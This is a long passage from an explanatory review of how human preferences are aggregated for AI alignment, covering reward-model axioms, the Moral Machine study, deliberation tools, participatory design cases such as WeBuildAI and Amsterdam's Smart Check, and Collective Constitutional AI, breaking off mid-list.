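Suppose a reward model scores answers by adding a fixed amount for each page and another for citing a source. It is trained on 100 raters' comparisons of three answers: a short one without a source, a medium one that is two pages longer and cites a source, and a long one that is one page longer than the medium one and also cites a source. Sixty raters prefer longer answers, and 40 prefer shorter ones. All 100 would slightly prefer an answer with a source to the same answer without one, but nobody shows them such a pair. Every pair they do see splits 60 to 40, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. The long and medium answers differ only by one page, so each page must add 0.27. The medium answer's two extra pages should then add 0.54, but it scores only 0.27 more than the short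 one, so the model assigns −0.27 to citing a source. Training a chatbot on this reward model would push it away from citing sources, even though all 100 raters prefer answers that cite them.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a model can rank two answers wrongly even when raters compare them directly and all prefer the same one. The proof covers reward models that score an answer by adding up values for its features and are trained with the standard formula or many similar ones. It uses two almost identical answers, so misordering them adds very little to the training penalty while the scores fit larger disagreements elsewhere. Such models can also fail to produce the ranking that a majority supports on every pair of answers, even when they could represent it. Halpern and colleagues report that later work has found failures of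 unanimity in more complex models too.

These proofs show that the failures are possible, but not that they are common. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violated them less often than the standard linear model on both synthetic and real data. It is not yet known whether the algorithm can be extended to non-linear reward models.

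### How far the result can fall short

Raters' choices contain some information about strength of feeling, because people tend to pick their favourite more reliably when they care more. The choices reveal less about how much people care as raters become more reliable overall. In the earlier example, 60 people slightly prefer X and 40 strongly prefer Y. If a unit of preference counts as a point in the formula for human feedback, the 60 choose X 73% of the time and the 40 choose Y 95% of the time, so Y wins with 54% of all choices. If the same people chose more consistently, as if every preference were three times larger, X would win with 57%.

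Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can matter. They put each person's satisfaction with an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a number β for how decisively people choose. At β = 5, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. They then defined a method's distortion as the worst possible value of this ratio:

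Best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction that the method delivers

To see how distortion arises, suppose 20 people out of 100 get a utility of 1 from answer Y and nothing from answer X, while the other 80 get 0.1 from X and nothing from Y. The average utility is 0.2 for Y and 0.08 for X, so Y is two and a half times as good. But at β = 5, raters' choices split almost exactly 50–50, so nobody could tell from them which answer is better.

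Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Standard training on human feedback does worse. Its distortion at β = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4 if training can change the model without limit. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

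An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a model so that people prefer its answers to those of any rival model at least half the time, on average. In the political example, the model would decline, present both sides or give a view, each a third of the time, so a user who asked twice might get a refusal and then an endorsement. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the model always gives that answer, so the method does little for an outvoted minority.

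All these figures are worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. They also depend on the assumption that people's satisfaction can be compared on one scale. An easier improvement is to ask each rater more than one question and record which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent group from a bitterly divided one, but that two can reveal the pattern of opinion under fairly mild conditions.

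### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to collect moral preferences for machines concerned self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built an online game in which a car's brakes fail and someone must die. Each session had 13 accidents, and for each one players chose between the outcome if the car stayed on course and the outcome if it swerved. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

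The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones.

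Among the 492,921 players who gave personal details, no trait such as sex, income or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. Countries differed more. The researchers analysed the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many East Asian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
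- **Southern:** according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*, mostly Central and South America and places once under French leadership.

The Western cluster had a much stronger preference for saving the larger number.

A government could not simply turn these results into law. Players also tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, and few people would defend a car that did the same. A German ethics commission had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features, which clashes with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion here, but should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash when a car kills a child.

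The votes also depend on how the game was set up. Players knew exactly who would die, information a real car would not have. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that in another survey, people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake as a default, whether or not that led to the best outcome. The worldwide totals also depend on how countries are weighted. One country had 448,125 respondents and another had 101, so counting each person equally gives the first country over 4,000 times as much influence.

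Whether a perfect poll could settle the matter depends partly on the earlier dispute about moral truth. *The Relativistic Car* explains that for a relativist, the same swerve could be right in one society and wrong in another because their dominant beliefs differ, while a universalist would say that at least one society is mistaken. But even a relativist would need to know what people really believe, and clicks in a game are weak evidence of that. *How does the method change what we measure* suggests a more modest use for such studies: informing the debate and showing where people's intuitions conflict with regulations.

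### Narrower questions and protected rights

Developers can avoid some conflicts by choosing what people vote on. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting produces no cycles when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. A developer could ask people how confident, from 50% to 99%, an assistant should be before it contradicts a user.

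The political example has a cycle because the third group puts the middle option, presenting both sides, last. If that group ranked it above declining, it would win. But a developer can't make people's opinions fit on one scale. Many questions about AI involve several things at once, such as accuracy, tact and safety, and whoever reduces them to one scale has already made part of the decision.

Another approach is to rule out some options before anyone votes. For example, a town could forbid sending ambulances to a despised minority last, however many residents wanted to. Hard rules in the documents that set out how chatbots should behave can impose similar limits. This is the best protection against a cruel majority, but people still have to agree on a list of rights and decide what happens when privacy conflicts with free speech.

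Rights can even conflict with what everyone wants, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970. In his example, a prude and a less prudish man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to be forced to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go to waste. If each man decides what he himself reads, only the less prudish man reads the book, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

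### Different defaults for different people

Three hundred people who disagree about political questions don't all need the same assistant. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reflect different views. It can present the range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a particular outlook, or vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. If users could choose a setting for political questions, each of the three groups could have its first choice, and the cycle would no longer matter.

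Developers could also train several reward models for different groups or adjust one to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Grouping people by age or nationality also risks giving a Brazilian user what the average Brazilian wants, even if that user wants something different.

The main limit of giving people different defaults is that one person's setting can affect somebody else. A user who chooses a blunt assistant mostly affects himself, but one who chooses an assistant that helps with stalking endangers another person. A town also can't give each resident a separate rule for ambulances. Different defaults work best for things like tone and format, and worst for decisions where people have most reason to object to one another's choices.

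### Agreeing for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could share fair political institutions. He hoped they could reach an "overlapping consensus", in which they support the same principles for different reasons. For example, a Catholic may oppose torture because people are made in God's image, while a utilitarian may oppose it because it causes suffering. They can agree to forbid an AI system from assisting with torture without settling who is right. Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it.

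Gabriel suggests human rights as a possible basis for such a consensus on AI. A consensus would be more stable than a decision made by a narrow vote, because people who lost the next argument would still have their own reasons to support it. But shared principles are often too general to guide a model. People who all support "respect for life" may want opposite answers to a terminally ill user who asks about assisted dying. Rawls also limited the consensus to reasonable views, and people will disagree about which views are reasonable.

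### Talking first

Deliberation, unlike voting, gives people a chance to change what they want. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* emphasises that participants should also be able to challenge how others have framed the question. The 300 people might propose a fourth option, in which the assistant presents both sides and gives a view only if the user presses for one. Discussion can also bring people closer to agreement on what the dispute is about, which makes cycles less likely even if people still disagree about the answer.

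A team that included researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help with such discussions. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helped small groups of people in the UK discuss subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the procedure:

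1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions with a ranked voting rule called the Schulze method.
4. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
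5. The system drafts revised statements, and participants choose between the original winner and the best revision.

Each question took about 15 minutes. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the mediated discussion, but not after simply sharing opinions. The team got the same results with a sample that matched the British population. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

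This is good evidence that software can help a small group find a statement its members will endorse. But endorsing a statement is easier than agreeing on an instruction. Everyone could accept that "young people deserve a stronger voice in politics" and still disagree about the voting age. A system that writes persuasive statements might also move people towards its own wording, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they reasoned well. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic discussion.

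Better discussion doesn't always produce agreement, either. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested messages during divisive online political conversations. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly. Both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions did not change.

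The Habermas Machine also includes a vote. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Researchers had tested several ways of combining people's preferences in an earlier version, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Participants who think they are reaching agreement through discussion may not realise that someone has already chosen a voting rule for them.

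## What changes when affected people take part in designing a system?

People who help design an AI system usually work within limits that someone else has set, and those limits largely determine how much their involvement changes. They may be able to change the wording on a screen but not what the software predicts, and they can rarely decide against having the software at all. The researchers who developed participatory design in Scandinavia could widen such limits by working with trade unions.

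### Unions, a ladder and a method

From the 1970s, Scandinavian unions worried that computers would replace skilled workers or reduce their jobs to routine. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers joined the unions in projects built on "mutual learning". The researchers studied how people did their jobs, and the workers learned what the technology could do. Both groups wanted computers to be tools that skilled workers controlled.

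The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1985 with the Nordic graphic workers' unions and designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. In workshops, typographers tried out mock-ups made of materials like cardboard, so they could object while changes were still easy to make. They also had a legal agreement backed by the unions. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that this independent power made the typographers' participation meaningful, and that later designers copied the workshops without it.

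In the United States, the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein had seen officials invite poor residents to meetings about urban renewal and then do what they had planned anyway. Her article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have. From the bottom, they are:

- manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people over or "cure" them of their complaints;
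- informing, consultation and placation, in which people may hear the plans, comment on them or even sit on a committee, but officials still decide;
- partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which citizens negotiate as equals, hold most of the votes or run the programme themselves.

Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification and that real life might have 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only power, and a higher rung isn't always better. A patient may want a say in what a screening tool looks for without wanting to run the hospital's computers.

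Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s, starts from what people care about rather than from who holds power. Designers move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the study of the office screen that showed a public plaza, the conceptual part was to ask whom the camera affected and what privacy means in a public place. The empirical part was the survey and interviews. The technical part was to examine how features, such as whether the system records the video, protect or threaten people's privacy.

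This method can reach bystanders whom no union represents. But the designers do the investigating, and they can learn exactly what bystanders want without giving them any power over the camera.

### Four degrees of influence

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew on these traditions and several others to distinguish four modes of participation. The invented ambulance service shows the differences:

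| Mode | What people do | In the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Residents answer a survey about rules A and B |
| Include | Discuss options that others have drawn up | Residents debate A and B with the engineers |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Residents and crews work out a rule C |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | A residents' body decides how to choose a rule, and whether to buy the software |

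The researchers then examined 80 papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors. Most of the projects only consulted people:

- All 80 let people influence the user interface, for instance how the system explains its results.
- Eight let them influence the model itself, such as its objective or the threshold for a decision.
- Eight involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose.
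- None let them rule out using AI.
- In 74, the project's leaders chose the participants.
- Three involved members of the community throughout.

Of the 68 projects that used methods like surveys, interviews and role-play to find out what people wanted, 57 did so only once. If these teams had worked on the ambulance service, most would have asked residents about the dispatcher's screen without mentioning the choice between shortening the average wait and shortening the longest one.

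The finding that nobody could rule out AI partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. A group that rejects AI early on is unlikely to appear in a paper about designing an AI system. In other respects, the sample may make participation look better than it usually is, since people who publish papers on participation probably take it more seriously than most developers do.

The interviewees wanted to do more but lacked time and money. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because they think participation can be worse than none if it exploits people, strengthens those who already have power or replaces something more meaningful. They claim that a team should say in advance how much influence it is offering, not that every project should hand over ownership.

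Some teams save time by using stand-ins for the people affected, such as actors playing patients in one project and teachers playing children in another. Other teams train a model to predict what each participant would choose, then use its predictions instead of asking them each time. A food charity's experience shows what this second approach can achieve.

### WeBuildAI: models that vote for people

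412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, redistributes food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. Its dispatchers match each donation with an organisation such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day one dispatcher may handle over 100 donations. 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. Software could distribute the food more evenly, but someone had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

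Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year letting the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations decide this together. The process had six steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and chose which one should get the food. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor.
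3. Participants could also write their own rule, awarding points for each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons because writing the rule had changed or clarified their views.
4. The 15 who stayed to the end looked at both of their models and at cases where the two disagreed. Ten chose the model that had learned from their answers, and five chose the rule they had written.
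5. For each donation, everyone's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda count, the points system described in the previous section.
6. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

Each model scores a pantry by adding up points. Suppose Sam's model subtracts 1 point for every 5 minutes of driving and adds 1 for every 10 percentage points of poverty. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty gets −2 + 1 = −1. One 25 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty gets −5 + 5 = 0, so Sam's model ranks the farther pantry higher. If Rosa's model subtracts 2 points for every 5 minutes and weighs poverty the same way, the scores become −3 and −5, and her model ranks the nearer one higher.

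All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They said they favoured the staff because the staff knew the whole operation. Since only three staff members took part, alongside eight people from recipient organisations, each staff member's model had about five times as many votes as the model of someone from a recipient organisation.

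The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the food arrived and that the charity didn't have their contact details, so workers at the recipient organisations spoke for them. But a pantry manager, for example, may care more about convenient deliveries than her clients do.

The researchers tested the finished system on 1,760 past donations:

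| | Dispatchers | Collective model |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 means equal shares, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food went to more organisations and poorer areas, and the trips still got shorter. This was possible because the dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently and remembered, rather than carefully weighing fairness against distance. Almost any sensible program might have done better than they did. The researchers compared their program only with the dispatchers and with random choice, not with a program whose weights an engineer had set alone, so the results can't show how much the participation contributed.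 The results also come from a simulation in which no volunteer could turn down a trip.

Participation more clearly changed what people knew about one another. Staff had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. Staff also found that they disagreed among themselves, with some favouring large organisations and others medium-sized ones. Most participants came to see the process as fair and to trust the charity more. One volunteer trusted it less, because she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

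The way the researchers asked also affected the answers, as it did for the gamblers in Las Vegas. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short trips. She saw a model based on each method and chose the one based on her comparisons.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who contribute parts of an AI system could govern it by a similar vote. The researchers haven't tried this; they assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

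### Amsterdam's Smart Check

412 Food Rescue was giving food away, and everyone who took part broadly supported its work. Amsterdam tried participation in a much less friendly setting, investigating welfare applicants.

Over six years, Dutch authorities using a national algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer AI system for welfare.

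In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and decides whether to send it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, an algorithm that would choose which applications to investigate. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year and keeping up to 125 people out of debt collection.

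The algorithm learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. The designers used a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. They defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so that an innocent migrant would be no more likely to face one than an innocent Dutch citizen.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved. In autumn 2021, officials also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others who spoke for them. After two more meetings, the Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It had three main objections, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam:

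- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to catch so few people was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

On proportionality, the Council pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose that 30 applications out of 1,000 are fraudulent, and that a fairly good algorithm catches 24 of them but also flags 97 honest ones, or 10%. Four out of five investigations would then be of innocent people. The city had a partial answer, because it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and could leave people in debt later.

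The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later told the journalists that the whole Council would never have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The Council had stopped working with the developers after six months.

### What the tests found

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model for bias. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts also checked the caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm, and found it in the opposite direction.

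To correct the model, the team gave past cases with significant errors less weight when the applicant was non-Western and more weight when the applicant was Western. This seemed to work, and the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In spring 2023 the city began trying it on real applications, with a person also reviewing each one.

| | Who was more likely to get a wrongful flag |
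|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals about equally likely |
| Pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

According to the journalists, the pilot model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. In their own analysis, they also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city hadn't checked for. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. It had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

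The city's account is more favourable. On openresearch.amsterdam, it reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, still says that Smart Check treats groups more equally and chooses cases better than staff do, although this text describes hopes from before the pilot. The accounts also differ on what the Council saw. The city says the presentation in late 2021 covered an analysis of bias, but the journalists date the first results to May 2022, two months after the Council's advice.

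The two accounts of the pilot's accuracy are hard to reconcile. The journalists' version deserves more weight, because they obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had judged real applicants, while the city's page is a short summary meant to illustrate citizen participation. The accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to. The model will have flagged only some of the 1,600 applications, and wrongly flagged even fewer, so a difference between groups could be partly due to chance. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure that the model did not discriminate, which is compatible with both accounts.

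The Council's advice therefore changed the list of variables, but the pilot's results and the politics of another welfare scandal stopped the project. The city suggests that the Council also influenced this outcome, since elected councillors later raised similar concerns. That is possible, but the project might well have ended on the same test results without the Council.

### Was the consultation a cover?

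Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2022 against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its plans look more democratic than they are. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels images participates in the first sense, but this work gives them no control over the system.

Amsterdam's project fits the charge in several ways. Officials had worked on it for about two years before they consulted the Council, and they continued after the Council told them to stop. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing members rather than asking them to vote. The city now says citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the project.

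The city probably wanted more than cover, since it changed the design, tested its own caseworkers, published the Council's objections, gave the journalists the model and dropped the project. Officials were open to evidence that Smart Check didn't work, but not to the argument that they shouldn't build it even if it did. They could have told the Council this at the first meeting, and its members could then have decided whether to spend six months on the project.

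Elected officials may sometimes be right to overrule an advisory group. The Council spoke for people on welfare, not for everyone who pays for it, and de Koning may have been right that no version would have satisfied the Council. A city in this position should publish its reasons for rejecting the advice so that voters can judge them.

### Who benefits from what people contribute

Another criticism is that developers take people's knowledge and keep the benefits. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) warn of co-optation, in which a company or government takes over a group's efforts and uses them for its own ends. They also distinguish inclusion from participation, since a person can belong to a group without ever voting or speaking.

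Critics who explain what is wrong with a system may make it easier to defend. The Participation Council wanted the city to abandon Smart Check, but its comments helped the city improve the system and present it as more responsible.

Payment solves only part of this. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour, which recognises the value of their time, but even a well-paid adviser can end up helping to build something she opposes. Who benefits from the result matters more. *Power to the People?* gives the example of Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to evaluate the employers who use it. Workers share what they know about employers and are warned about bad ones in return. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project in which people without formal training helped to build translation systems for over 30 African languages, producing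 data that researchers had lacked.

People can also have good reason to advise on a system they oppose. If the city was going to run Smart Check anyway, older applicants were better off without a rule that counted their age against them. By refusing to help, the Council would have avoided involvement but left those applicants worse off. Officials may present advice on part of a system as approval of the whole, and the Council reduced that risk by putting its opposition in writing.

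However, removing a variable may achieve less than it seems to. Smart Check didn't use gender or nationality in the pilot but was still more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, just as leaving out race didn't make the American hospital algorithm fair. The Council's advice improved the design, but nobody has shown how many people it spared from an investigation.

### What gets lost between talk and data

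Even well-meaning developers have to turn what people say into something a computer can use. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 "participation brokers", the researchers, activists and others who bring people into AI projects and translate their contributions for the engineers. Some brokers said participants became frustrated when discussion of their problems narrowed to the labels a model needed. The brokers and data scientists usually chose the set of labels.

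Suppose a woman on welfare explains that her sister sometimes pays for her groceries, that she doesn't know whether this counts as income, and that she is afraid to ask because the last official treated her as a liar. A data scientist may record this as "undeclared income: yes". The record is accurate, but it leaves out the unclear form and the rude official, two problems the city could fix without an algorithm.

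Something similar happened to the Council's objections. The city dealt thoroughly with the objection to using year of birth, which a programmer can delete from a list of variables in a minute. The Council also objected that the city shouldn't profile its citizens without democratic control, which no change to the code could fix. The city answered this and the other wider objections mostly with extra care over personal data.

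Lee and colleagues acknowledge that turning people's views into numbers loses nuance, but an algorithm can't run without numbers. The remedy is to let people check the result. In WeBuildAI, participants saw graphs of their own models and the cases that the models got wrong. For one man, the model that best matched his choices would have been the wrong one to pick. He rejected a model that matched 90% of them in favour of his own rule, which matched only 76%, because he thought that policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

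Several brokers preferred to involve people in testing the finished model, when participants can say in ordinary language whether it works. In some projects in poorer countries, local experts decided at this stage whether a model was good enough to use. Cooper and Zafiroglu spoke only to brokers and looked for projects with a good reputation. Participants might describe these projects less favorably, and ordinary projects may lose more of participants' input in translation.

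### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena think that this loss of meaning explains why participation so often changes little, even when officials are sincere. They call the problem the "legibility trap", and their argument runs as follows:

1. A public body can account only for participation that it has documented.
2. It fixes the categories for documenting participation in advance, for example by counting meetings or sorting comments into themes.
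3. The demands that would restrict it most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, don't fit those categories.
4. So it records plenty of participation while leaving out whatever would have tied its hands.

If this is right, keeping better records won't help, because the records are part of the problem.

One study examined 22 documents about three American cases. In one, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score families when someone reports possible child abuse. The county mentions six community meetings about the project, but the participants identified in the documents are people like caseworkers, service providers and a judge, while the families appear only as data.

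Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. At a council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. One councillor answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that this response reduced her objection to one preference among others. A 2021 law requires a hearing and a vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define.

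Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four conditions: a binding power to refuse, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on those who want the technology, and an annual review. Even so, a lawsuit claimed that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents from the commission. The commission's nine volunteers also had no full-time staff.

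The Amsterdam case supports only half of this argument. The city recorded the Council's demand to stop in plain words and published it, so the demand fit the official categories. But the demand had no force because the Council could only advise. This suggests that the main problem was the Council's lack of power rather than the paperwork, although the paperwork may matter more where officials are less candid.

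The theory also risks fitting any outcome. It counts officials ignoring people as the trap, and when Oakland passes a strong law and the police resist it, Pandey and Saxena say the trap has moved elsewhere. They do say they would be proved wrong if good design work alone gave a community real control over a public AI system, with no outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed. But their own evidence comes from three American places, and they had to judge for themselves what the documents left out.

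### When participation changes the outcome

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which similar teams build the same system, some with the people it affects and some without. The evidence comes from a few cases that differ in many ways, so it can suggest what helps but not how much.

Involving people early helps because fewer decisions are settled. The typographers in UTOPIA could change a cardboard computer in an afternoon, while the Participation Council came to a project after two years of work. Lee and colleagues mention a case in Boston, where officials used software to draw up a schedule of school start times, partly to reduce racial disparities. The designers had overlooked things that mattered to the people affected, who objected, and the city never adopted the schedule. It might have done so if the designers had consulted them first.

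When participation starts early, people find it hard to discuss software they can't see, so several brokers began with a demonstration. This makes the discussion more concrete, but it also suggests that the answer will be software. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Participants who are first shown a fraud detector are unlikely to raise that kind of question.

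The power to say no matters most when people object to a system's purpose rather than its details. Scandinavian unions had this power, and Oakland's law provides a version of it, although the elected council, not the commission, has the final vote. Where people already share the purpose, as at 412 Food Rescue, they can achieve a good deal without a veto if they can change something important, such as the system's weights. Participants also need time and help. Those in WeBuildAI revised their views over several sessions, and a volunteer commission without staff can't easily check what a police department tells it.

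Vetoing a new system can also keep a bad one in place. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. But the Council gave its advice in March 2022, before the city had published any comparison between the algorithm and its staff. People with the power to refuse a new system should first see how well the current one works, and should be able to demand changes to the current one too.

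## How have AI companies used public input to decide how their models behave?

Amsterdam's officials knew whom Smart Check would affect, because everyone it scored had applied for welfare. A company that makes a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, cannot narrow down its stakeholders in this way, because nearly everyone is one. The same model may help a child with fractions, a widow with her pension and a politician with a speech that affects people who have never used a chatbot.

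It is also harder to know what to ask the public about a general-purpose model than about software with a specific purpose. Volunteers at 412 Food Rescue could compare two pantries because they knew what the software was for. Someone asked how cautious a general-purpose model should be would reasonably want to know who is using it and why. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), based on interviews about participation in commercial AI labs, reports that involving the public is difficult when a technology has no clear use.

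Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked roughly 1,000 people how their models should behave, and each company decided for itself what to do with the answers.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies new ways of governing technology, asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution Claude was using, and the company's paper *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing the model's values.

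The project used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers then use these choices to train the chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles make democratic oversight easier than traditional methods do. Citizens can read a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and object to it, whereas a file of raters' clicks contains no stated principle to dispute.

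For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company. The sample resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools could not balance it by race. Participants also needed some familiarity with generative AI, because people in an earlier pilot had been confused and had written off-topic statements. This requirement made the exercise workable, but it excluded people who don't follow news about chatbots and may still be affected by them.

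The team then turned votes into principles:

1. It wrote 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution.
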